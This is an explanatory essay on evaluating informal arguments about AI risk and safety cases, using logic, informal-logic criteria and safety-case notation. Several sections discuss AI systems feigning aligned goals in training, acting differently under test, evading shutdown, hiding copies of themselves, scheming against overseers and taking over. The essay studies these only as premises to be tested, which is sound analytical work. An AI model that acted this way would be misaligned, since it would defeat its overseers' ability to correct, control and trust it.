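# Judging informal arguments about AI safety when key premises cannot be verified

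## What validity and soundness mean for an informal argument

Most arguments about whether advanced AI is dangerous, or whether a particular AI system is safe, are informal, meaning that people make them in ordinary language and don't prove their steps in a formal system. Examples include an essay warning that future AI systems could escape human control and a developer's explanation of why its new model is fit for release. Both usually rely on a claim about what goals a system has or will have, which nobody can check directly. To judge such arguments, a reader needs two ideas from logic, validity and soundness, and some sense of how they apply outside formal logic.

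In logic, an argument consists of premises and a conclusion they are meant to support. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that every toaster is made of gold, everything made of gold is a time machine, and therefore every toaster is a time machine. This argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but it is unsound because both premises are false.

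An argument can also be invalid even when its premises and conclusion are all true. Consider the argument that all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. Every statement in it was true while he held the office, but the same pattern would show that the Earth is a basketball, because all basketballs are round and the Earth is round. A flaw in an argument that AI is dangerous therefore doesn't show that AI is safe, nor does a flaw in a developer's safety argument show that the system is dangerous.

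### Two running examples

The first example is a risk argument, an argument that AI systems are likely to cause catastrophic harm:

1. Very capable AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours. *(premise about values)*
2. Such systems would be able to disempower us.
3. So they probably will.

The second is a safety argument, an argument that a given system is unlikely to cause severe harm in a given use:

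1. This system has no harmful goals. *(premise about values)*
2. A system without harmful goals will not deliberately cause severe harm.
3. So this system will not deliberately cause severe harm.

Serious authors on either side write at much greater length, but much of their writing can be summarized by arguments like these. A premise about values concerns the goals or preferences a system has, or will have, beyond what people have seen it do. The safety argument is close to what *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls a "trustworthiness" argument, in which the system is able to cause harm but the developer argues that people can trust it not to.

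The safety argument is valid as it stands, but the risk argument is not, at least if "valid" means that the premises guarantee the conclusion. A system could have goals that conflict with ours and the means to disempower us, yet never find it worthwhile to use them. Anyone defending the risk argument therefore has to justify the step from "would be able to" to "probably will".

### Soundness is a fact, confidence is a matter of evidence

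Suppose a coin lies under a cup and somebody argues, "The coin shows heads. If it shows heads, Ana wins the bet. So Ana wins the bet." This argument is valid. It is also already either sound or unsound before anyone lifts the cup, and lifting the cup changes only what people know. If nobody ever lifts it, the argument may still be sound, but nobody will be able to show that it is.

The safety argument is in much the same position. If "has harmful goals" is clear enough to be true or false of a piece of software, which is disputable, then the first premise is true or false regardless of what tests the developer has run. A developer who cannot demonstrate the premise may still have a sound argument, but she cannot show that it is sound, and that may be reason enough not to rely on it. The same applies to arguments that AI is risky. "You can't prove that AI systems will have conflicting goals"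 is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it does not affect whether the premise is true.

If the system in the safety argument is one of the very capable systems that the risk argument is about, the two arguments' premises about values cannot both be true on any natural reading, so at most one of the arguments is sound. A reader with little evidence might still reasonably give each premise about an even chance of being true.

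Validity is easier to check than soundness, because it depends on how the statements relate to one another and not on facts about the system. But ambiguous wording can make it harder to check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries", which can mean that they are visiting some dignitaries or that they are dignitaries on a visit. An argument that starts from that sentence may be valid on one reading and invalid on the other. Words like "goals" and "harm" can easily cause the same problem.

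### Deductive and inductive support

Premises support a conclusion deductively when their truth would guarantee it, and inductively when their truth would only make it probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* illustrates both with Socrates. He must be mortal if he is a man and all men are mortal. If he is Greek and most Greeks eat olives, he probably eats olives, but he might not. Philosophers call an inductive argument strong if its premises would make the conclusion likely, and many call it cogent if the premises are also true.

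The word "probably" in a conclusion doesn't reliably show whether an argument is deductive or inductive. For example, someone might argue that it has rained every day this month, that if it has rained every day this month it will probably rain today, and therefore that it will probably rain today. This argument is deductive because the premises guarantee the conclusion, even though the conclusion is about a probability. The risk argument also ends in "probably", and its defender can present it either way. He can offer it as an inductive argument, in which the two premises make disempowerment likely. Or he can make it valid by adding the premise that systems with such goals and such abilities will probably use them. Adding the premise doesn't remove any doubt, because the doubt about the inference now applies to the new premise.

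Philosophers have struggled to distinguish deductive from inductive arguments. One popular account classifies an argument by what the arguer intends. On that account, "Dom Pérignon is a champagne; so, it is made in France" is deductive when it comes from someone who thinks champagne is made only in the Champagne region of France, but inductive when it comes from someone who thinks any fizzy wine is champagne. Govier, in *The Great Divide*, finds the distinction problematic and observes that textbooks and research papers still use it. The label matters little here, because a reader can ask at each step whether the premises would guarantee the next claim and, if not, how likely they would make it.

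### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient

Soundness is an awkward test for a reader to apply, because it turns on truth and the reader has only evidence. There are also complaints about it as an ideal. *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument* (1998) sets out two of them. Soundness is not necessary for a good argument, since good inductive arguments lack it, and it is not sufficient, since an argument can have true premises and simply beg the question. (The paper has sympathy for the first complaint and less for the second, on the ground that "p, therefore p" is hardly an argument at all.)

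Informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments as people make them in public debate, law, medicine and other settings, has an alternative. Johnson and Blair, who helped establish the field, introduced it in their 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* explains that the premises of a good argument must be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Premises are acceptable if they are true or otherwise reasonable to hold, and relevant if they give the conclusion at least some support. They are sufficient if together they give it enough support to warrant accepting it as true, likely or plausible.

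An "acceptable" premise, in the sense the test requires, is one that people ought to accept, whether or not they do. Govier insists on this distinction in *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, treating whether people accept a premise as a descriptive question and whether they ought to as a normative one. Everyone at a company may accept that its model has no harmful goals, and everyone on a forum may accept that very capable systems will have conflicting goals, but this agreement doesn't make either premise acceptable.

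Both running examples easily meet the relevance criterion. The safety argument also does well on sufficiency, because its premises would guarantee its conclusion, while the risk argument is weaker until someone supplies the missing step. On acceptability, neither gets past its first premise. The test usefully separates objections to a premise from objections to the step, but it doesn't specify how much support is enough, and two careful readers could apply it to the same premise about values and disagree. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair reviewed the three criteria after thirty years of criticism and concluded that they still have a place, though in "much-modified roles".

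### Safety cases and natural language deductivism

Engineers have their own reasons for wanting a stricter standard. In nuclear power, aviation and several other industries, developers write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe the usual course of events: the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, somebody inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to the people who decide, who may be a board of directors or a regulator. Their sketch for an AI system has four parts:

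- The scope fixes the system and the conditions of use for which the case holds.
- The objectives fix what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, a chance of one in ten million per year or more of an event with at least 1,000 deaths counts as unacceptable.
- The arguments are the claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives.
- The evidence is whatever supports those claims, such as test results and reports from outside experts who tried to make the system misbehave.

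The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until they see a convincing argument that it is safe. Critics think an adequate safety case is very hard to write or review and that the document can create a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

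*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for reforming safety cases in general, takes its standard for how good a safety case's argument must be from natural language deductivism, an approach in informal logic. In its original form, which the philosopher Leo Groarke defends, a reader treats every informal argument as deductive and supplies any unstated premise needed to make it valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an argument that a certain pill causes miraculous weight loss because Dr. Oz, a television personality, says so. Adding the premise "if Dr. Oz says it, it must be true" makes the argument valid. The argument is still terrible, but the reader can now see that the added premise is the problem. If the premises of a valid argument, taken together, are plausible rather than certain, the conclusion is plausible too.

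Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps of a safety case to be deductive wherever possible, and they accept premises that are "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain. Barrett and colleagues adopt this approach for AI, requiring every deductive step to be valid and every inductive step to reach a threshold of probability or credibility set in advance. Unlike Groarke's version, this one leaves some steps openly inductive, mainly those from evidence to a claim.

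Barrett and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an AI system that criminals might use for a new type of cyberattack. The claim is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect such an attack and take the system offline. Three smaller claims support it, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and running an emergency protocol. Together with a stated assumption that these activities follow one another without delay, they entail the seven-day limit, so the first condition holds. The claim about the emergency protocol, however, rests on a successful drill, which does not guarantee that the protocol will work when needed. Whether the drill is good enough depends on how closely it resembled a real emergency. Barrett and colleagues imagine a reviewer who produces evidence that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure. If that evidence is good, the step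 from the drill to the claim may fall below the threshold.

Barrett and colleagues call an argument that meets both conditions logically sound, though they acknowledge that formal logicians use the word slightly differently. The difference matters a great deal for a premise about values. Evidence can meet a threshold and still mislead, so an argument can be sound in the safety-case sense and have a false premise. It would then be unsound in the classical sense, which is the sense that bears on whether anyone gets hurt.

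Philosophers have objected to deductivism too. Godden, in *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy*, argues that it fails as a universal standard for evaluating arguments, and that a reader may recast someone's argument as deductive only if the arguer is aiming at that standard or ought to be. Shecaira (2018) thinks Groarke probably overestimates how well the theory explains what ordinary arguers are doing, and finds it more promising as a norm. Neither objection counts much against using deductivism in safety cases, because a developer who asks a regulator for permission to release a dangerous technology plausibly ought to aim at the deductive standard. A blogger with a hunch about where AI is heading may not be aiming for that, so a reader who recasts the hunch as a deduction should be careful not to attribute premises the blogger would reject.

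### What "verified" can mean

People who call a premise verified may mean that they have proved it, that they have observed it, or that the evidence for it is good enough to act on.

Proof is a method of logic and mathematics that some researchers hope to apply to AI under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Proving that a system has no harmful goals would first require a formal definition of a harmful goal, and neither running example includes one.

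Observation takes more care than one would expect. Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case in which an analyst reads a test report and records that a system "passed N tests". If failures along the way don't matter, almost any system will pass N tests eventually. The analyst has to make the narrower claim that the system met N successive demands without a failure and that there were no other failures. Even then, she has observed only the tests. She has to infer from them that the system is reliable, and concluding that a system has certain goals would require a longer inference.

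Natural language deductivism uses the remaining sense, good enough to act on. As Barrett and colleagues put it, one reasons as if the premise were true once the evidence is weighty enough. Weighty evidence has to discriminate between the claim and its denial. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a developer who checked the method for marking test results as right or wrong, but only on an earlier version of the system. If the requirements have since changed and the developer knows nothing else about how the method works, that evidence is worthless for the new version. How weighty the evidence must be depends on the decision, since a mistake about a system that could kill thousands does more harm than a mistake about a spam filter. For car electronics and aircraft software, published standards specify how much rigour each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for the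 most advanced AI systems in 2025, which left developers to choose for themselves.

A premise about values can most likely be verified only in this last sense, if at all, and whether a system's behaviour or internals can supply the evidence is a separate, hard question. People easily confuse one sense with another. A developer who announces that her team has verified that a model has no harmful goals may mean only that the team observed no harmful behaviour in its tests. An author who sees one system deceive its testers and writes that very capable systems will have goals that conflict with ours makes the same kind of leap towards the opposite conclusion.

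## Writing the argument out and testing whether the conclusion follows

Arguments about AI usually come as a few paragraphs of prose or a sentence in a press release, and they almost always leave something out. Before judging one, it helps to write it out in full:

1. Find the conclusion, and decide whether the arguer presents it as possible, likely or certain. "AI could cause a catastrophe" needs far less support than "AI will cause a catastrophe".
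2. Write down the premises and number them.
3. Supply the missing warrant, which is the often unstated claim that licenses the step from the reasons given to the conclusion.
4. Check that each key word keeps one meaning throughout. An argument that trades on a change of meaning commits the fallacy of equivocation.
5. Check for circularity, which occurs when a premise already relies on the conclusion.
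6. Check that the conclusion goes no further than the premises do.

Supplying the warrant takes the most judgement. It's more useful to ask what general belief the arguer is relying on than to add "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", which makes any argument valid but only repeats the step in question. If several beliefs would justify the step, the fair choice is the weakest, since a stronger one makes the argument look worse than it is.

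### A safety argument: "it passed every test"

Suppose a developer announces that her new model passed every test and is therefore safe. She doesn't say "probably", so a reader should take the conclusion as certain until she qualifies it. She should also explain what she means by "safe". If she means that the model won't cause severe harm when customers use it, her argument is:

1. The model caused no severe harm in any test.
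2. So the model will cause no severe harm in use.

The conclusion doesn't follow, just as passing a driving test doesn't guarantee that a learner will never crash. The developer is assuming that the tests represent real use well enough that a model capable of causing severe harm in use would have caused some in at least one test. Once she adds that warrant, the argument is valid.

It is also much easier to attack. Her testers may have tried a few thousand requests, while customers will make millions. The testers may have tested the model on its own, while customers will connect it to their email and bank accounts. The model may also behave differently when there are signs of a test.

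The remaining checks show that "passed" may not mean "caused no severe harm". If refusing 95 out of 100 harmful requests is enough to pass a test, a model that passed every test may still have helped with some harmful requests. The argument may also be circular. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer cites a test to show that a system lacks some ability, but whoever built the test assumed that AI systems lack it. Similarly, testers who assume that a model has no harmful goals may never give it an opportunity to pursue one, and then cite the clean results as evidence that it has none.

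Finally, the conclusion probably goes too far. Even if the tests are a fair sample of real use, finding no severe harm in them supports "the model will rarely cause severe harm" much better than "the model will never cause severe harm". The developer would have a better argument if she made only the weaker claim.

### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

Safety engineers have a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) that makes warrants hard to leave out. The writer draws a safety case as a tree with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. In CAE, an "argument" is a single step that connects claims to one another or to evidence. Every step follows one of five templates, and Barrett and colleagues use three of them. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess, and evidence incorporation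 ties a claim to a piece of evidence. The writer can attach a warrant, which engineers call a side-claim, to each step.

In their cyberattack example from the previous section, the three claims behind the seven-day limit are:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff then revise the safety case, which can take at most five days if the total is to be seven.
- Staff take the system offline within one day of the safety case's main claim becoming false.

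All three claims could be true and the whole process could still take ten days, because staff might wait between activities. If the monitoring team reports an attack on Friday evening and nobody reads the report until Monday, the developer loses more than two days that none of the claims covers. The side-claim that there are no delays rules out such waits.

The deduction uses two rules. With conjunction introduction, the writer joins the three claims into one using "and". With modus ponens, she infers the conclusion from that combined claim and the statement "if that claim is true, so is the conclusion". The side-claim supplies the second statement. Barrett and colleagues recommend using only these two rules for the deductive steps, partly because people seldom get them wrong. A writer who follows them cannot derive the seven-day limit without writing down the assumption about delays, and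 a reviewer can then ask about weekends.

Steps from evidence to claims are treated the same way. The step from the successful drill relies on the side-claim that the drill was representative of real conditions. The developer needed the same warrant to argue from "it passed every test".

CAE also has a place for defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

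- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An example would be a record of a real emergency in which the same staff took three days.
- An undermining defeater calls the evidence itself into question, as when somebody discovers that the drill's timekeeper made up the times.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step between them. If the staff knew about the drill a week in advance, the drill happened as reported and the claim may still be true, but the one no longer gives much reason to believe the other.

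A substitution in the same case depends on a more doubtful side-claim. It goes from the claim that no new type of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection to the claim that no new AI-enabled attack will. The side-claim has to explain why past attacks are a good guide to AI-enabled ones, which is not obvious because the safety case was written out of concern that AI might make attacks worse. Barrett and colleagues don't defend this as a strong argument and point out that it counts only financial harm.

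Barrett and colleagues warn that an argument neatly drawn as a tree in this notation can still contain circularity and equivocation. One of their examples is a safety case in which "uplift", the help that an AI system gives to attackers, has a stricter meaning in the higher claims than in the claims that support them. They also recommend adding "completeness claims" wherever a step assumes that the writer has thought of all the relevant cases. For example, the larger argument containing the seven-day fragment deals with conventional and novel cyberattacks separately, so it works only if every cyberattack is one or the other.

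### A risk argument: two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the standard argument for existential risk from AI of equivocation. An existential risk, as they use the term, is a risk of human extinction. Slightly reworded, the argument as they reconstruct it is:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
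2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

The second premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which implies that an AI system could be brilliant and still have no goal except to make as many paperclips as possible.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but that the charitable readings use "intelligence" in different senses. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and it makes the loss of control plausible. In the orthogonality thesis, however, Bostrom uses "intelligence" roughly for skill at finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon call this instrumental intelligence, and such a skill could plausibly serve any end. If the word changes meaning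 between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" in both places would not fix the argument, whichever meaning is chosen. Suppose it means general intelligence throughout. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up, and even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why. A mind that greatly outperforms ours in virtually every domain should be able to do the same, so it is no longer clear that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals.

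Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider its electricity supply and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can consider these things would not also consider whether its goal was worth pursuing. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

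Müller and Cannon's dilemma depends on the inference that a system able to reflect on its goal would give it up. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals but rejects this inference. He argues that a system whose goal is to make paperclips still has that goal while it considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It will therefore choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be keeping its present goal. One exception would be if a more powerful AI system threatened to destroy every paperclip in reach unless the first system changed its goal, and offered 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The first system would then change its goal, but only because doing so led to more paperclips.

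Häggström also answers the objection that the Go program cannot have certain thoughts. A thought is weakly accessible to a system if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can come to accept it. A superintelligent system can consider anything that humans can. But greater intelligence makes false beliefs harder to accept, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" can only mean "important for winning at Go", then it is false that some things are more important than winning at Go, and the program rejects the thought because it is intelligent.

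That last move assumes that importance is always relative to somebody's goals. Häggström leaves open whether there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone wants. If there are, a superintelligent system might discover them, but it would also have to care about them to rescue Müller and Cannon's argument. The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals a system can have, not which beliefs. A system might know that turning people into paperclips is wrong and do it anyway. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is possible. Kant held that insight into what is right brings motivation with it, and Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon consider moral insight without motivation and reply that anyone who relies on it needs to defend it substantially.

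There are also simpler reasons to doubt that a system's reflection on ethics would ensure human survival. Reflective, intelligent people already want very different things, and some of them have wanted to exterminate others. A system might question its goals only after it had done the damage, or it might question them and settle on something worse. Müller and Cannon say that there are some arguments for thinking human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might come to agree, though they don't advocate this view and add that extinction need not involve harming anyone.

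So can anyone repair the argument? One way is to drop the word "intelligence". Call a system highly capable if it is far better than humans at achieving goals in a wide range of real environments, whether or not it is good at anything else. Then:

1. Developers may well build a highly capable system.
2. Being highly capable would not stop a system from having goals that it could best achieve by destroying humanity, or from keeping them long enough to act on them.
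3. If both of those things are true, there is a realistic prospect that a highly capable system will have such goals and escape human control.
4. A highly capable system that had such goals and had escaped human control would destroy humanity.
5. So there is a realistic prospect that AI will destroy humanity.

This version does not equivocate, because "highly capable" means the same thing in every line. The capability it describes is broad enough to make a system dangerous, and the conclusion follows. Müller and Cannon title their final section "There is, as yet, no sound argument to existential risk from AI", which is a stronger claim than that one reconstruction fails. At the end of the paper, they qualify this by allowing that the classical argument may be sound or that there may be another sound argument they haven't considered.

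The repaired argument may still be unsound. Its claim that a highly capable system could keep a destructive goal depends on Häggström's mechanism, which works best for a system that judges everything else by one definite final goal. He doubts that humans have such a goal, and AI systems may not have one either. A system with vaguer goals might well change them, for better or worse.

The warrant in the third line is even more doubtful. The orthogonality thesis establishes at most that destructive goals are possible. Harmless goals are also possible, and developers will be trying to produce them. To show that destructive goals are a realistic prospect, a defender needs evidence about the goals that training gives AI systems. The defender has repaired the logic, but the argument still depends on a premise about values that nobody can check directly.

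### An argument whose form is beyond dispute

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, organise their discussion around an argument so simple that nobody could object to its logic:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. So AI systems will destroy humanity.

This is modus ponens again, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways a premise could be false, which they call survival stories. The first premise would be false if scientific obstacles stopped AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, or if humanity banned the research. The second would be false if extremely powerful systems had goals that kept them from destroying humanity ("alignment"), or if humans could reliably detect and disable the systems whose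 goals would lead them to do so ("oversight").

"Destroy humanity" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The argument concerns the next few thousand years. A reader who accepts the second premise because AI might one day make all the important decisions, and then takes the conclusion as a prediction that everyone will soon be dead, has introduced an equivocation that isn't in the argument.

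The conclusion is also misleading because it is stated as a certainty, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't believe that AI is certain to destroy humanity. They use the argument as a framework for estimating how likely each survival story is. They also say that the framework puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. That doesn't seem to follow, because an argument's validity is no reason to believe its premises, and a sceptic can decline to accept the second premise without having a survival story of her own.

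Most of the reasoning is therefore in the arguments for the premises, and these arguments are not always valid. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* examines the case against the alignment story, part of which is that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours because people will build them to benefit some humans over others. Svarc replies that conflict doesn't entail destruction. Nation-states pursue long-term goals that favour some people over others and come into serious conflict, but this alone is no reason to expect them to destroy humanity. A defender of the argument needs to explain how the conflict would lead to destruction.

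Another part of the argument relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain things, such as power, are useful for such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. Svarc thinks this thesis is too weak to support the argument. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. The argument needs a much stronger claim, which Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system's best chance of getting what it wants, all things considered, is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. He finds no defence of this claim in the paper.

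Svarc follows the third step of the procedure by writing down the missing warrants, which he calls "unstated bridging premises". Once written down, they look much less obvious than "AI systems will have conflicting goals" or "power is useful".

In their published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they are sympathetic to both points but never meant to prove that alignment will fail. They offered considerations that make it less likely to succeed, and these need not entail destruction. They also question the comparison with nation-states. States keep the peace partly by deterrence, which requires that each side can hurt the other, and humans may be unable to hurt a vastly more powerful AI system. They add that states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe too over thousands of years. They suggest that an AI system would be more likely to seek power at our expense if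 humans treated it badly, for instance by constantly replacing it and frustrating its goals. They also cite recent experiments in which advanced models schemed against their overseers.

The reply is fair, but it changes the argument. Svarc's objection defeats the reasons offered for the second premise if the wording is "will destroy humanity", but not if it is "might well destroy humanity", and the weaker wording supports only a correspondingly weaker conclusion. The point about deterrence is also weaker than it seems. It removes one reason for a powerful AI system to leave humans alone, but it doesn't give the system a reason to attack them. Bad treatment might give it one if the system had the right sort of goals, and whether it would have them is again a question about values.

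The argument from the survival stories also assumes that the list is complete. Showing that each of the four is unlikely supports the conclusion that humanity is unlikely to survive only if there is no fifth story. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested one in which well-behaved AI systems keep the dangerous ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add it and agree that, in principle, their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they don't think they have missed much. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, which usually works because people know why guests miss parties. The comparison makes their list seem more reliable than it is, because people have no similar experience of civilisations surviving superintelligent AI.

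### Arguments against existential risk

Sceptics leave out warrants as often as anyone else. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, write out several arguments that they find in newspapers, interviews and blogs. They don't attribute the finished versions to particular people, since they are after the best reading of a line of thought and not the exact views of whoever voiced it. One of them, the Argument from Human Frailty, is roughly this:

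1. AI poses an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part. *(Frailty includes ignorance, recklessness, greed and bad regulation.)*
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. If people can reduce the risk in this way and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to spend much on studying scenarios in which AI takes over.
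5. So there is little need to spend much on studying such scenarios.

The argument is valid. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise, because several groups of researchers could each work responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate, or combining results without enough care, is itself a human frailty. They accept that this answer has some merit, but point out that if every such failure counts as frailty, then any harm from any technology is ultimately due to human frailty, and the premise is true but uninformative. Reducing frailty in this wide sense may also require people to study takeover scenarios, if only to learn which mistakes would be fatal, and that would cast doubt on the fourth premise.

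This is very like the charge Müller and Cannon bring against the other side. "Frailty" needs a wide meaning in the first premise, to cover every route to disaster, but a narrow one later, where it refers to familiar failings that people have ordinary reasons to correct and can correct without thinking about superintelligence. No single meaning makes all the premises plausible at once. The risk argument survived a similar objection because its defender could find one notion that worked throughout, but it's hard to see what the corresponding notion of frailty would be.

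The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument fails at a different step. Before a superintelligent AI system could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints. They would have to build the system, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, or give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and they might still switch it off. At each checkpoint they have an opportunity to intervene, so the conclusion is that humans are able to prevent the threat. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more briefly that the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is not to build one.

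The missing warrant is that people would recognise a checkpoint when they came to it and would then act together. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, because new abilities in AI systems have surprised the people who built them and competition gives companies a motive to play down the danger. They also observe that no leading developer joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter, but this is weak evidence of what developers would do if the threat were clear and immediate.

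They are more dismissive of the checkpoints that come after superintelligence. In their view, such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and hide copies of itself, so nobody could count on switching it off. That conclusion needs its own warrant. A superintelligent system by definition greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain, but it doesn't follow that it could defeat every precaution humans had taken in advance, just as a chess grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player.

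Even if a defender of the checkpoints argument met all these objections, its conclusion would still be only that humans *can* prevent a catastrophe. The repaired risk argument ends with a realistic prospect that AI will destroy humanity. Both conclusions could be true, since people often fail to prevent things they could have prevented. To deny the risk, a sceptic has to show that humans probably *will* intervene in time, and the existence of checkpoints doesn't show that.

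## Sorting the premises by the kind of check they allow

If an argument is valid, any remaining doubt is about its premises, and different premises need different kinds of checks. People often demand an experiment when only reasoning could settle a premise, or keep reasoning about a premise they could measure.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is a good source of examples, because she goes through one argument for existential risk ("x-risk") looking for gaps. In brief, the argument is:

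1. Superhuman AI systems, if people build them, are likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it from humans.

Grace thinks somebody could probably fill some of the gaps, although she doesn't know how, and she doesn't claim that they are fatal.

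### Five kinds of premise

Some premises can be tested now because they concern things people can observe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that human values are fragile, because without just one component, such as boredom, the best future by the remaining values might be a single perfect moment repeated endlessly. Grace replies that a system that learns from many examples doesn't make the mistake of deleting a component. Image generators learn human faces from examples, and they almost never leave out the nose. Anyone can confirm this by looking at a few hundred generated faces. The step from faces to values still needs a warrant, because it's much harder to confirm that a system would learn values as accurately as it learns faces. As a reader commented under Grace's post, people's values are not directly observable, and their behaviour may be a poor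 guide to them.

Other premises, such as "This system has no harmful goals", concern the hidden state of a system that already exists. Grace considers a system that understands its situation during training and pretends to have the goal its developers want, so that they will release it. She uses *d* for the distance between the values a system ends up with and the values its developers intended. She thinks *d* could well be very small if the system isn't pretending, and that more data would make it smaller, but that *d* could be almost anything if the system is pretending. The system might behave just as well in training either way, so nobody can determine *d* from the training results. People have to infer it from behaviour or from the system's internals, and there are formal limits on what such inferences can establish.

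Most of Grace's gaps concern systems that nobody has built yet. They include how quickly AI systems would improve themselves, how much of the world's thinking they would do, how much of that thinking would serve their own goals, and whether those goals would reach far enough into the future to make seizing power worthwhile. She calls several of these questions empirical or quantitative. She grants that economic and technical forces may make AI systems more goal-directed, but disaster requires a certain amount of goal-directedness, and naming the forces doesn't show that they are strong enough to produce it. She also observes that taking over the universe would help her find romance, but it would be so difficult that the idea is laughable. An AI system might find a takeover easier than she would, but how much easier is another empirical question.

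People usually check a claim like this by extrapolating from existing cases and giving a reason to trust the extrapolation. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, so she wouldn't expect a system somewhat smarter than one person to produce still better weapons on its own. She also applies the whole argument to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and can do things far beyond any individual. Corporations cause problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. A defender can answer that corporations consist of humans, or that they aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace responds that the argument should then include whichever of these features makes the difference. Naming that feature is useful even to someone who accepts the argument, because it identifies what the forecast depends on.

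Claims about future AI systems can become testable with time. In 2022 Grace described a possible future in which people mostly wanted systems that turn inputs into outputs, like the text generator GPT and the image generator DALL-E, rather than systems that try to bring about outcomes. Developers now sell agents that pursue a task through many steps, so researchers can study part of this question in existing products. The claim that later agents will be goal-directed enough to be catastrophic is still a forecast.

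People have to test claims about all possible minds by reasoning. The standard example is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Finding a brilliant system with a trivial goal would confirm only that one combination, and finding a thousand with benevolent goals would not refute the thesis, because it is about what is possible. People can test it by, for instance, describing how a mind with a given combination would work or looking for a contradiction in the idea.

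Some people argue that a system with inconsistent preferences will be under pressure to make them consistent. Grace imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It tries to fix the inconsistency by valuing oranges and pears equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas, now likes bananas as much as pears, and still prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. This example shows, without any experiment, that self-correction doesn't always make a system more consistent. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successes, but that is a claim about real systems, and reasoning alone can't confirm it.

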